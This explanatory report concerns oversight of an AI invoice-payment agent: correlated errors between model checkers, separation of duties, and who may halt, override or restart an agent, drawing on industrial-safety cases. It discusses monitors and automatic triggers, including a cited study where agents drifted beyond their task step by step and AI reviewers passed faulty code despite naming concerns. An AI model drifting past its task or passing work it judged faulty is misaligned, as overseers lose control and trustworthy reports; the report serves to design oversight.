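An organization might save money by replacing the second clerk with a second agent, which can check all 400 invoices a day. But a checker built on the same model as the invoice agent may misread the same invoices for the same reasons. If the invoice agent gets 2 percent of invoices wrong, it makes 8 errors a day. A checker that independently misses 10 percent of those errors lets through 0.8 a day, or four in a five-day week. If a checker built on the same model misses 70 percent, it lets through 5.6 a day, or 28 a week.

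The two agents do not have to be nearly identical for this to happen. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for two systems that each give yes-or-no verdicts:

share both get wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. Suppose the invoice agent is wrong on 2 percent of invoices and the checker is wrong on 10 percent of the same invoices. With no correlation, both are wrong on 0.2 percent, or 0.8 invoices a day. With a correlation of 0.286, both are wrong on 1.4 percent, or 5.6 a day. The checker's error rate is still 10 percent, but it now misses 70 percent of the invoice agent's errors.

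Gorbett and colleagues measured correlations of about this size. They had 15 models judge the same true and false statements, and read each verdict both from the model's answer and from its internal activity. When they set both methods to accept the same number of statements, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.25 for the answers and 0.28 for one way of reading the internal activity. With the internal readings, a second model exposed only about 40 percent of the more accurate model's errors. Their models made many more errors than the invoice agent does, so the correlations may not carry over exactly.

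Other tests also show that models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. On questions about Colombian law, models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026).

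Adding more checkers brings little improvement. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. To find how many independent votes the panel was worth, Kohli used the formula

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.79 effective votes, so people also share errors, but far fewer. Many of these items are ambiguous, and models may share fewer errors on invoices, where the answer is usually in the documents.

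Researchers disagree about how much it helps to use a checker from a different model family. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and found that checking worked best when the checker and the solver came from different families. Stronger models were more likely to accept a wrong solution if it came from themselves or a related model. But in the tests by Gorbett and colleagues, two models from different families both accepted 8.9 percent of the false statements, compared with 8.4 or 9.8 percent for two models from the same family, depending on how the researchers read the models' internal activity.

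The tasks probably explain much of the difference. In the study by Lu and colleagues, models read solutions written out by another model and tended to accept those resembling their own. Gorbett's models judged statements presented without explanations. A checker that reads the invoice agent's explanation is closer to the models in Lu's study, so it should come from a different model family than the agent. The company can also withhold the explanation and have the checker work from the original documents. Reid and colleagues similarly recommend that voting agents not see each other's answers before giving their own.

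A different model can also be a worse reviewer. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed code drafts by GPT-5.5 and fixed 26 failing drafts but broke 5 working ones. With the roles reversed, GPT-5.5 fixed 3 and broke 13. These reviewers could rewrite the code, but a payment checker should only be able to hold a payment and refer it to a person, so that a mistaken objection causes a delay and not a new error. Mistaken objections would be common, since a checker that is wrong on 10 percent of invoices would dispute 34 to 39 correct ones a day.

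The decision to approve work also should not depend only on the checker's overall verdict. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) reports 163 reviews in which an AI reviewer named a specific functional concern about faulty code but still passed it. The invoice company could have its checker give separate answers about the supplier, the amount and possible duplicates, and have ordinary software hold the payment if any answer indicates a problem.

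Ordinary software can do much of the checking. A short program can compare the bank account with the supplier's file, the total with the purchase order and the invoice number with past payments, without a language model's blind spots. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) shows why fixed tests are valuable. Claude caught all five ordinary bugs in every run when reviewing code written by a model of the same family. For bugs that only someone with outside knowledge of the business would recognize, AI reviewers caught anywhere from none to all, depending on the bug and the model. An equivalent for invoices is a discount agreed by phone, which neither agent can know about unless someone records it.

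There is little direct evidence on invoices. In *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026), a group of agents matched nine invoices against expense records and caught three errors in the extracted data by checking one another's work. That is encouraging, but nine invoices are too few to show how often such checks miss errors.

COSO suggests comparing the outputs of independent models as one method of validation, along with fixed algorithms and human review. Given these measurements, a company should not assume that two models are independent, but it can test its own pair. If staff recheck every invoice for a little over six working days, they will find about 50 of the invoice agent's errors. They can then give those 50 invoices to the checker, without the invoice agent's answers, and count how many it gets wrong. If it gets 35 wrong, its miss rate is 70 percent, and the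 company still needs people to check a substantial share of the payments.

### Which roles to keep apart

The four steps also help distinguish the roles of the people around the agent. The owner is responsible for what the agent gets done, so that role belongs with initiation and implementation. Whoever sets the agent's limits ratifies payments in bulk, because setting a $5,000 limit amounts to approving every matched invoice below that amount in advance. The approver ratifies larger payments one at a time. Whoever halts the agent acts on what monitoring finds.

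At the invoice company, the accounts payable manager owns the agent and may approve invoices of up to $25,000 under the delegation matrix. Combining these roles was less risky when clerks prepared the invoices, because a clerk could refuse the manager's request to enter a false invoice or report it, whereas an agent may follow its new instructions. An owner who can change the agent's instructions can therefore initiate a payment, and should not also approve it.

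| One person holds both roles | What could go wrong | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Owner and limit-setter | Raises the limit to meet a target for speed or cost | The owner proposes a limit; someone in risk or compliance decides |
| Owner and approver | Has the agent prepare a false payment, then approves it | Another finance manager approves |
| Limit-setter and approver | Raises the limit to $25,000 at noon, lets a $24,000 invoice through without approval and restores the limit at one | Separate them, and log every change |
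| Owner and the only person who can halt | Keeps a faulty agent running because a halt would hurt the month's results | Give at least one person outside the owner's team the power to halt |
| Approver and a person who can halt | Little, since a halt cannot send money | Allow it |

The power to halt an agent is easier to combine with other roles because a halt cannot by itself produce a fraudulent payment, though a malicious or mistaken one can still cost the company late fees. The person who sets the agent's limits can also have this power, but someone else should have it too, because the person who set a limit may be slow to admit that it was too loose.

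When duties are separated, the engineer who configures the agent should be grouped with its owner. The engineer can write new instructions and propose new settings, but should not approve the agent's payments or put a new limit into effect alone.

### Small firms

A firm with three office staff cannot divide these roles among five people. *Control 2.8* allows for this by basing its requirements on how the agent is used. An agent for personal use needs no separation, and one that a team shares needs one person to create it and another to approve it. Only agents used across the enterprise, such as those that deal with customers, need a different person for each step of creation, review, approval and deployment. This helps small firms with low-risk agents, but an agent that pays suppliers is risky even in a small firm.

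Fama and Jensen argued that small organizations can combine the steps if the people who make the decisions also bear the cost. A sole proprietor who approves a bad payment loses their own money, so the firm doesn't need a second person to guard against the proprietor's self-dealing. The firm still needs protection from a dishonest bookkeeper, an outside fraudster and the agent's errors.

Where full separation is impractical, BDO recommends compensating controls, such as independent review, supervisory approval, monitoring of exceptions and reconciliation. In a small firm, the bookkeeper could run the agent while the owner sets its limits and approves larger payments. The same person then sets limits and approves payments, but that person also bears the loss. The bank can require the owner's approval for any new payee and send its statements directly to the owner. An outside accountant can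 then reconcile the books.

Reconciliation finds a loss only after the money has gone, so the firm has to decide how much it could afford to lose in the meantime:

largest loss before a check = daily payment cap × working days between reconciliations

With a cap of $10,000 a day and a reconciliation every 21 working days, the agent could send out $210,000 before anyone compared the books with the bank. A weekly reconciliation cuts that to $50,000. If the firm also lowers the cap to $4,000, it can lose at most $20,000, but more payments will have to wait for the proprietor.

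## Who should be able to halt an agent

A company can let many people halt an agent because a halt cannot send money to anyone, but each extra person may also halt it needlessly. Engineers and regulators have had to decide who can stop escalators, trains, assembly lines and refineries, and they decided differently for each.

### Four questions about any stop

Perez asks four questions about every arrangement for stopping a system: what people can stop, how quickly and with what side effects ("technical affordances"); who may stop it ("interruption authority"); what evidence justifies a stop ("epistemic triggers"); and whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence ("epistemic standing").

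| Question | Escalator | Refinery | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can people stop? | The whole staircase, immediately | The process, in a set order | One payment, all payments or the whole agent |
| Who may stop it? | Anyone present | Qualified operators, regulators and courts | The company has to decide |
| On what evidence? | A hazard in plain sight | Readings beyond limits set in advance | Duplicate payments, a burst of activity, a supplier's complaint |
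| Whose knowledge counts? | Any bystander's | Certified experts' and officials' | Clerks', engineers' and sometimes suppliers' |

The answer to the second question depends on the other three, which is why everyone should have access to a stop button on an escalator but not in a refinery. The invoice agent falls between the two. A clerk can recognize a duplicate payment at a glance, but a gradual change in which suppliers the agent favors may be visible only in a month of records.

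### Anyone present

The person who notices a fault is often not the person in charge, so letting anyone halt the agent saves the time it takes to find someone with permission. Toyota's assembly lines are a well-known example. They follow a principle Toyota calls *jidoka*, or "automation with a human touch", in which a machine that detects an abnormality stops itself and a worker who notices one pulls a cord. According to Toyota UK's *Andon*, every worker may stop the line over a threat to quality.

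In practice, pulling the cord requests a stop. LeanBlog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) explains that a pull lights a lamp while the line keeps moving to a fixed position, which gives a supervisor time to solve the problem. The line stops only if the supervisor can't solve it by then, at a point where the work stations are still in step.

Because most pulls disrupt work so little, workers can pull the cord often. LeanBlog's *What Is an Andon Cord?* (2012) cites a 2007 BBC report that workers pulled it 2,000 times a week at one Toyota plant and about twice a week at Ford. Both had a cord, so the cord alone doesn't explain the difference.

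SiliconANGLE's *Why 'human in the loop' falls short* (2026), a commentary by the industry analyst Jason Bloomberg, discusses applying jidoka to AI agents by letting anyone in an organization halt any automated process without risking blame. But people who don't understand an agent will sometimes halt it for bad reasons. For example, a purchasing assistant might halt an agent that makes three payments to one supplier in an hour, not knowing that the supplier sent three invoices.

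Toyota's delay between the alarm and the stop also can't be copied directly. A car with a loose part can move a few more meters without much harm, but an agent may send several irreversible payments in that time. The invoice company's software should therefore hold outgoing payments as soon as someone raises an alarm, while the agent keeps reading and matching invoices. The overseer then releases the payments or halts the agent completely.

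### The overseer

Process plants reserve the decision to shut down for trained people, who know the order in which to close the valves. Perez notes that US federal rules assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators", while other employees have only a right to refuse work that they reasonably believe would kill or seriously injure them. Gaube and colleagues hold that overseers can intervene only if they understand enough to recognize a problem and have the control to act on it. The accounts payable clerk meets both conditions, because the clerk knows what a normal invoice looks like and has the pause button on screen.

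A trained overseer can still misread a warning. In 2014, several high-pressure alarms sounded in the control room at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas. Perez reports that the staff blamed a familiar problem with condensation in the pipes, when the cause was a toxic chemical whose release killed four workers. Even an overseer who recognizes the danger may carry on. Pilots break off only about 3 percent of the unstable landing approaches they are supposed to abandon. The clerk has a duller job than the plant staff or the pilots, watching 400 payments a day that are nearly all correct, and Bloomberg warns that attention wanders in that kind of work.

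The clerk also sees only part of the agent's behavior. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight: real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight, in which developers look for trends across many tasks, and compliance oversight, which enforces laws and contracts. If the agent starts overpaying one supplier by 1 percent on every invoice, an engineer reviewing the month's totals is more likely to catch it than a clerk with 72 seconds per payment, so the engineer also needs a way to halt the agent.

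### The owner

The owner knows the consequences of a halt best, such as which suppliers are waiting and which discounts expire that day. A single decision-maker also avoids confusion. The Code of Federal Regulations requires operators of offshore oil and gas platforms to identify one individual with "ultimate work authority". Everyone on the platform must know who that is at all times. In an emergency, that individual may take whatever action they judge most effective.

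Owners also have a reason to keep the agent running, because they answer for its results. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND: "The incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch." Vermeer was talking about AI companies, which lose ground to competitors and disrupt their own operations if they shut a system down, but an accounts payable manager with a monthly target has the same problem on a smaller scale.

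Owners sometimes stop their own systems. Perez recounts that in August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that a model it was developing had reached the company's critical threshold for cyberattack ability. OpenAI paused internal work that used the model without stronger security controls, but continued developing the model.

### An independent control function

Risk, compliance and security staff are candidates for halt authority because they gain nothing from the agent's speed and can see problems that affect several agents at once. A public regulator, rather than an internal department, holds similar authority in aviation. In March 2019 the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second fatal crash, before investigators had found the cause. The order also provided for a safe stop by letting planes already in the air continue to their soonest planned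 landing.

People in an independent control function usually work at a distance from the activity they oversee, which can make them slow to act. The FAA was the last of the world's main aviation regulators to ground the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, two days after China's regulator did.

People far from an agent's work can also halt too much. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, the US Department of the Interior suspended deepwater drilling for six months. Perez writes that a court blocked the order because the department had assumed every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed, and that the department then withdrew the order and issued another to the same effect. A security team that hears about duplicate payments could easily make the same mistake and shut down every agent in the finance department, including those that only write reports.

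### An automatic trigger

Jidoka began in 1896, when Sakichi Toyoda, whose family later founded Toyota, developed a device that automatically stopped a loom when a thread broke. Workers no longer had to watch a loom that was running well.

Process plants apply the idea on a much larger scale. A safety instrumented system uses sensors, control logic and shutdown valves to bring the plant to a safe state when a reading crosses a set limit. A common design also does this when power or a signal is lost. Mark Nitzberg, of the University of California, Berkeley, suggests to Hall that data-center chips could work similarly, running only while they receive a permission message every minute.

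Of the five options, only automatic triggers are fast enough to catch an agent in the middle of a burst of errors. They can also catch errors that build up gradually. Perez cites a study in which agents drifted beyond their task one reasonable step at a time, and a simple monitor detected about 95 percent of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened.

An automatic trigger halts an agent only under conditions that somebody anticipated and can measure. In 2004 gas leaked from a corroded pipe into the basement of a Glasgow factory and exploded. The basement had no gas detector, so no alarm sounded. Likewise, an invoice agent that pays a convincing fake supplier at its normal pace won't trip a limit on the number of payments.

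People can tamper with triggers too. In 2017, investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant that attackers had written to reprogram the safety controllers. Staff learned of the malware only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

### The Chevron fire and California's rule

On August 6, 2012, a corroded pipe was leaking at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. The unit kept running while workers stripped insulation from the pipe, which then ruptured. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Status Change Summary*, a cloud of flammable vapor engulfed 19 employees, who all escaped before the worst of the fire. About 15,000 people from the surrounding area sought medical treatment in the following weeks.

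Before the fire at its Richmond refinery, Chevron let any worker stop unsafe work. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Investigation Report* (2015) found that workers had used this authority successfully over skipped steps, bad weather and missing protective equipment. On the day of the fire, nobody formally used it to shut down the unit, although several people thought someone should. One worker recommended a shutdown and walked away to let the head operator decide. Another asked whether to stop and rethink the job, was told it was an emergency, and gave up: "I don't want to take any flack for stopping the job myself."

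The board gave several reasons why stop-work authority fails. Workers believe that someone more senior should decide, don't want to delay the job, fear reprisal, or go along with the group. They also have to decide in the middle of an emergency. The board had found similar problems after a 1999 fire at another California refinery, where stopping the job might have meant contradicting a supervisor while the company paid idle contractors.

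California's refinery rule took effect in October 2017. As published by the California Department of Industrial Relations, it requires refineries to have procedures that ensure three powers:

- Any employee, including a contractor's, may refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm.
- Any employee may recommend that the operator in charge shut down a process, partly or completely, because of a safety hazard.
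- The qualified operator in charge may order the shutdown.

The refinery must document every recommendation and every shutdown. Employees may also report hazards anonymously, and the refinery must answer written reports in writing within 30 days. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* (2016) justifies these powers on the ground that employees are often the first to notice a hazard and are sometimes the only source of information about it.

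The Chemical Safety Board wanted California to go further and let workers stop work they perceived as unsafe until the employer resolved the matter or the regulator stepped in. California's compromise makes sense for a plant that is dangerous to shut down in the wrong order. Its weakness is clear from the Richmond case, where workers recommended a shutdown and the unit kept running. The new rule would have required the refinery to record the recommendation and given the operator explicit authority to act on it, but the operator could still have declined.

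The offshore regulations give workers more authority. Anyone on a platform may stop work that creates an imminent danger, and everyone who receives the instruction must comply immediately. The person in charge of the work must then make sure it stops in an orderly and safe way.

The board had more confidence in criteria written in advance, so that staff facing a leak would only have to check whether it met the conditions for a shutdown, without weighing the risks on the spot. Chevron has since written such a protocol for leaks. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, tells Hall that AI companies also have to decide in advance how they will respond. For the invoice agent, a criterion might be to pause payments if two are made against one invoice number. A clerk who follows it is carrying out company policy and doesn't have to persuade a manager.

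An oil industry association filed two lawsuits challenging California's rule in 2019 and dropped them in September 2024 under a settlement, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* (2025). The state proposed amendments in November 2025. A bill in the 2025–26 session of the California Legislature would require employers to put the same three powers in place by April 2027.

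### When a halt is worth its cost

The criteria have to specify how strong the evidence must be, which depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose a clerk sees a warning sign and estimates a probability *p* that the agent is at fault. Let C be the harm a needless halt does, and H the harm a justified halt prevents, minus any harm the halt itself causes.

If the clerk halts the agent, the mistake costs C when the alarm is false, for an expected loss of (1 − p)C. If the clerk lets the agent run, the mistake costs H when the alarm is real, for an expected loss of pH. Halting is the better choice when

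pH > (1 − p)C

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + H)

Suppose that pausing the invoice agent for the rest of the day costs $2,000 in late fees and overtime, while an unstopped fault would send $200,000 to the wrong accounts before the agent reached its daily cap. A justified halt then saves a net $198,000 (H), and the threshold is 2,000/200,000, or 1 percent. The clerk should halt the agent if the chance of a real fault is above 1 percent, even though the alarm is very probably false. At the threshold, 99 of every 100 halts would be needless, and their total cost of $198,000 would equal the saving from the one justified halt.

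An alarm can be useful even when most of its warnings are false. Suppose the agent develops a serious fault on 1 day in 500, and an automatic monitor catches 95 percent of these faults but also raises a false alarm on 5 percent of normal days. In 10,000 days, the monitor raises 19 real alarms and 499 false ones, so only 3.7 percent of alarms are real. That is still well above the threshold for halting the agent, so the company should halt it at every alarm.

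Suppose the accounts payable manager's budget bears the full $2,000 cost of a halt but only a tenth of any lost payments, with the rest coming out of a central reserve. The manager's share of a $200,000 loss is $20,000, which makes H $18,000 and raises the threshold to 2,000/20,000, or 10 percent. For any alarm between 1 and 10 percent, including the monitor's, a halt is better for the company but worse for the manager. Even an honest manager who follows the budget will therefore let the agent run too long.

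Control functions can have the opposite bias. If the risk team takes the blame for the full loss but bears only $200 of the cost of a halt, its threshold is about 0.1 percent, and it will halt the agent far too often. The company can correct both biases by making each decision-maker bear the same share of the halt cost as of the loss. If the manager's budget bore a tenth of each, the manager's threshold would return to 1 percent.

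Nobody will know *p* precisely, but a rough guess is often enough, because a clerk can usually tell a 1-in-5 suspicion from a 1-in-1,000 one. The formula also weights every dollar of loss equally, so a firm that could not survive a $200,000 loss should halt sooner than the formula suggests. H should include harm to suppliers and customers, even when the company would not have to pay for it.

### The price of asking first

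Many companies would have a clerk call a manager before halting an agent. Suppose a fault makes the agent send six wrong $1,000 payments every minute. If the manager takes 20 minutes to reply, the wait costs $120,000, which is 60 times the $2,000 cost of a needless halt.

Asking first does have a benefit, since the manager may recognize a false alarm. Even if the manager is always right, though, asking saves only the $2,000 halt when the alarm is false, and it costs $120,000 when the alarm is real. The clerk should ask first only if

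p < 2,000 / (2,000 + 120,000) = 1.6 percent

Above that threshold, the clerk should halt the agent and then call. For a halt that costs $1 million, the same calculation gives a threshold of 89 percent, so the clerk should ask first unless the fault is almost certain. A quicker reply also raises the threshold. If someone on call answers within a minute, the wait costs only $6,000 and the threshold for the $2,000 halt rises to 25 percent.

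The company also needs a rule for when nobody replies, as Victorian railways had. Crews warned oncoming trains with detonators, small explosive charges clipped to the rail. Perez quotes the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, which required a driver who heard one go off to stop and to treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. The invoice company can likewise keep a halt in place until someone with the authority to lift it does so.

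### Matching authority to the cost of a halt

These calculations support letting many people make halts that are cheap, reversible and local, and letting fewer people make expensive ones. Suppose 200 employees can pause the agent for the day, and each does so needlessly once a year. If each pause costs $2,000, the total is $400,000 a year, so this saves money only if it also prevents more than two $200,000 faults a year. If the same employees could only hold a single payment, at $5 each time, their needless halts would cost $1,000 a year.

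| Halt | Cost if needless | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|
| Hold one payment | $5 | Any employee |
| Hold all of the agent's payments for an hour | $200 | Anyone in finance or purchasing, or an automatic trigger |
| Pause the agent for the day | $2,000 | The overseer, the owner or the control function |
| Pause every agent in the company | $500,000 | The security lead on duty, under criteria set in advance |

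The costs are illustrative, but each company can estimate its own. Anyone who may order a larger halt may also order any smaller one. A purchasing assistant who suspects a problem can hold the agent's payments for an hour, which gives the overseer time to decide whether to pause the agent for the day.

The last row gives fewer people authority because a company-wide fault is harder to recognize. A clerk who sees one agent misbehave has little basis for judging whether the others are affected, and will misjudge *p* more often than someone who can see all of them. The stopping rule alone doesn't justify the restriction. If a fault in every agent would cost the company $50 million, a $500,000 halt has the same 1 percent threshold as the $2,000 one. Because waiting could be so costly, the security lead must be reachable at any hour and able to act without an executive's permission.

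Railways similarly vary the effect of a passenger alarm according to the harm a stop could cause. On modern trains, pulling the alarm at a platform applies the brakes. Between stations, it only alerts the driver, who decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform, where people can get off safely.

Passengers also need to know that someone has received the alarm. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm when smoke filled their carriage, but they saw little response and could not open the doors. About 13 climbed out onto the track. Much the same happened at Clapham Common in 2023, according to Perez. An employee who reports a faulty agent and hears nothing may likewise try something riskier, such as deleting the agent's files.

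### An agent that is dangerous to stop

Giving many people a halt button seems wrong for an agent whose sudden stop could itself do harm. Suppose an agent adjusts the cooling of a chemical company's reactor. It starts to cool too little, and if nobody intervenes, the company will lose a batch worth $1 million. But halting the agent would leave nothing controlling the cooling valves, which would cause an expected $3 million in damage.

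In this case, C is $3 million. H is the $1 million batch minus the $3 million halt, or −$2 million, so even a justified halt does more harm than the fault. The formula gives a threshold of 3/(3 − 2), or 300 percent. No probability can reach that, so nobody should stop this agent suddenly over this fault, even if they are certain the fault is real.

The company could instead hand over control in stages. An operator switches the valves to a conventional controller, checks that the temperature holds, and only then pauses the agent. If this costs $50,000, H is $950,000 and the threshold is 5 percent, which an alarm can easily meet even if it could never justify shutting the agent off abruptly.

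The handover takes training, so only a qualified operator should carry it out, but any employee should be able to call for one, as in California's refineries. The company could also automate the handover, so that anyone could start the full sequence by pressing a button. Authority to halt the agent could then be almost as broad as authority to stop an escalator, because automation would make halting the agent nearly as safe.

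Stopping a machine can cause a disaster when the people who stop it don't know what it is holding in check. In July 2013 an engineer parked a freight train loaded with crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The engineer set too few hand brakes, so the train also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. That night the locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers. Perez describes how the air pressure then leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. The firefighters had the authority to stop the engine, and they followed the railway's instructions. The reactor's staff need instructions that cover the cooling as well as the agent.

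### Protecting people who halt in good faith

Authority to halt an agent is of little use if employees expect to be punished for using it. The stopping rule also applies to an employee's own decision. Suppose a clerk would pay $900 to avoid a reprimand for a needless halt and values the credit for a justified one at $100. That clerk will halt the agent only when an alarm is at least 90 percent likely to be real. If the company replaces the reprimand with a short form that the clerk would pay $1 to avoid, the threshold falls to about 1 percent, the same as the company's.

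Companies often make the mistake of judging a halt by how it turned out. A clerk who halts the agent over alarms with a 2 percent chance of being real is doing what the company should want, even though 98 in 100 will be false alarms. A manager who reviews only the outcomes will conclude that the clerk panics. The fair test is whether the evidence at the time met the criteria for a halt, so the company needs to record what the clerk saw.

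A ban on reprisals, like the one in the offshore regulations, is necessary but doesn't remove every deterrent. The Chemical Safety Board cites a 2010 study of 2,600 workers, mostly in oil and gas services, who stepped in on only 39 percent of the unsafe acts they saw. They worried that the other person would become angry or defensive, and doubted that they could stop the work effectively. A no-reprisal policy does little about a colleague's irritation. It helps more to give the clerk written criteria to point to and a control that works without anyone else's cooperation.

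Pay can also discourage halts. California requires refineries to check at least every five years whether their incentive programs discourage employees from reporting hazards. If the invoice company bases clerks' bonuses on how many invoices they clear, each halt costs the clerks money, so the company should leave halted time out of the bonus calculation.

### Nuisance and malicious halts

If many people can halt an agent, some will misuse that ability. One British train operator recorded 219 malicious alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. Transport authorities have sometimes responded to the risk of misuse by making the control harder to find. Washington's transport authority didn't publicize its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranksters, and it ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled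 the rider.

Penalizing misuse afterward is the safer approach. London's railway byelaws forbid anyone to activate an emergency system "without reasonable cause", which punishes pranks but not honest mistakes. The invoice company could use the same standard. Perez points out that nobody may be able to trace who pressed an escalator's stop button, but the company would know who halted the agent if employees had to log in to do it.

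Requiring a login removes anonymity, which some employees need for protection. California's refinery rule suggests that the invoice company could let people report concerns about the agent anonymously but require a name to halt it. The company would have to answer anonymous reports far faster than the 30 days refineries have, because at $6,000 a minute the agent would reach its daily cap in a little over half an hour.

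Outsiders might try to trigger halts too. A fraudster who knows that a burst of duplicate invoices pauses the agent could send such a burst, then telephone the accounts team with an urgent request while staff are paying suppliers by hand. Pausing the agent may still be correct, because the clerk cannot tell the trick from a real fault. The company can protect itself by keeping the same approval limits and supplier checks in force while the agent is off.

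## Who may override a decision or restart an agent

A clerk needs only a suspicion to pause the invoice agent. Overriding the agent's decision means making a different one, so the clerk must understand the matter and have the authority to decide it.

Suppose the agent refuses to pay a $4,200 invoice because the bank account on it differs from the one in the supplier's file. The supplier phones to complain, and the clerk thinks the invoice is probably genuine. The clerk may pause the agent but may not pay the supplier. Payment would first require accepting the new bank details, which only the accounts payable manager and more senior people may do under the company's delegation matrix.

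The matrix is right to demand more for a payment than for a pause. Say a late payment costs $100, while a payment to a fraudster loses the full $4,200. If *p* is the probability that the invoice is genuine, paying is the better choice only when

100p > 4,200(1 − p)

which means that *p* must exceed 97.7 percent. The clerk who should pause the agent on a 1 percent suspicion of a fault has to be almost certain before paying. The phone call doesn't provide that certainty, since a fraudster would call too.

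A workable rule is that people may override the agent only on decisions they could make themselves if the company had no agent. The clerk may pay a $900 invoice that the agent wrongly rejected as a duplicate, because clerks may pay matched invoices of up to $5,000. For the changed bank account, the accounts payable manager can call the supplier on a number already on file and update the details. Another finance manager should then approve the payment, because the accounts payable manager owns the agent.

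Withholding money takes less authority, and any employee may hold a single payment. But a final refusal to pay could breach a contract, so someone with authority over the contract should make that decision.

### Formal and real authority

A manager with the right to override the agent may still have little control over what it does. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". In their economic model, a superior and a subordinate must choose among several projects, some of them very costly. Each tries to learn what the projects are worth. The superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e.

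A superior who knows the projects picks the best one, worth B. A superior who doesn't know them could still overrule the subordinate, but might blindly pick a costly project, and so does better to accept the subordinate's proposal. That proposal is worth αB on average, where α measures how closely the subordinate's interests match the superior's. Leaving aside the effort of finding out, the superior can expect

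EB + (1 − E)eαB

The superior has formal authority throughout, but real authority only with probability E.

Suppose a reviewer at the invoice company may override any of the agent's 400 daily decisions but has time to examine only 40. E is then 0.1. The reviewer knows nothing about the other 360, so the agent in effect makes 90 percent of the decisions.

Aghion and Tirole modeled conflicting interests, but an agent's mistakes have the same effect. If the agent always reaches a decision (e = 1) and is right 98 percent of the time (α = 0.98), the share of right decisions is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.98, or 98.2 percent. Reviewing a random 40 of the day's 400 invoices cuts the errors from 8 a day to 7.2, even if the reviewer never misses one. If software picks out the 40 most unusual invoices and half the errors are among them, the reviewer can catch 4 a day.

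The company could ask the reviewer to examine all 400 invoices, but the reviewer would then have 72 seconds for each instead of 12 minutes. In the model, overload and urgency both make a superior more likely to accept proposals without examining them. *The red flag for AI?* (Palmer, 2026) compares universal review to an 1865 British law that required a man with a red flag to walk ahead of every self-propelled vehicle. Palmer prefers testing, live monitoring and selective review, but would keep prior human review for a small class of decisions that seriously affect an individual.

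Review after the fact is also limited by the cost of reversing a decision. In an arrangement Aghion and Tirole describe, the subordinate acts without asking, and the superior steps in later only if the loss exceeds the cost of stepping in. For example, the company will let a $120 overpayment stand if recovering it takes $300 of staff time.

In the model, a subordinate who expects the superior to interfere puts less effort into finding good projects. This matters less for a software agent, which doesn't get discouraged when a manager reverses its decisions, but the people who review its work may well get discouraged. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into categories. Client advisers had formal authority to override it, but according to Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, heavy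 workloads, poor training and unclear guidelines often kept them from doing so. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* adds that some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they drew attention from higher up.

### Whether overrides improve decisions

Even a reviewer with time and permission can make matters worse. For yes-or-no decisions, the effect is easy to calculate:

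accuracy with overrides = AI's accuracy + share of right overrides − share of wrong overrides

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analyzes seven clinical datasets in which medical staff made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The groups ranged from 7 orthopedists to 274 endoscopy professionals. In the table, an override is any final decision that differs from the AI's.

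| Task | Staff alone | AI alone | Staff with AI | Right overrides | Wrong overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 203 | 249 |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 72 | 102 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 55 | 25 |
| Bleeding risk in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 414 | 702 |
| Inflammation in the gut | 78% | 81% | 80% | 339 | 360 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 546 | 360 |
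| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 1,199 | 424 |

In four of the seven datasets, wrong overrides outnumbered right ones, and the staff would have done better to accept every answer the AI gave. Those were the four tasks on which the AI was more accurate than the staff. Five of the datasets used a simulated AI, so they are better evidence about how people respond to advice than about any particular product.

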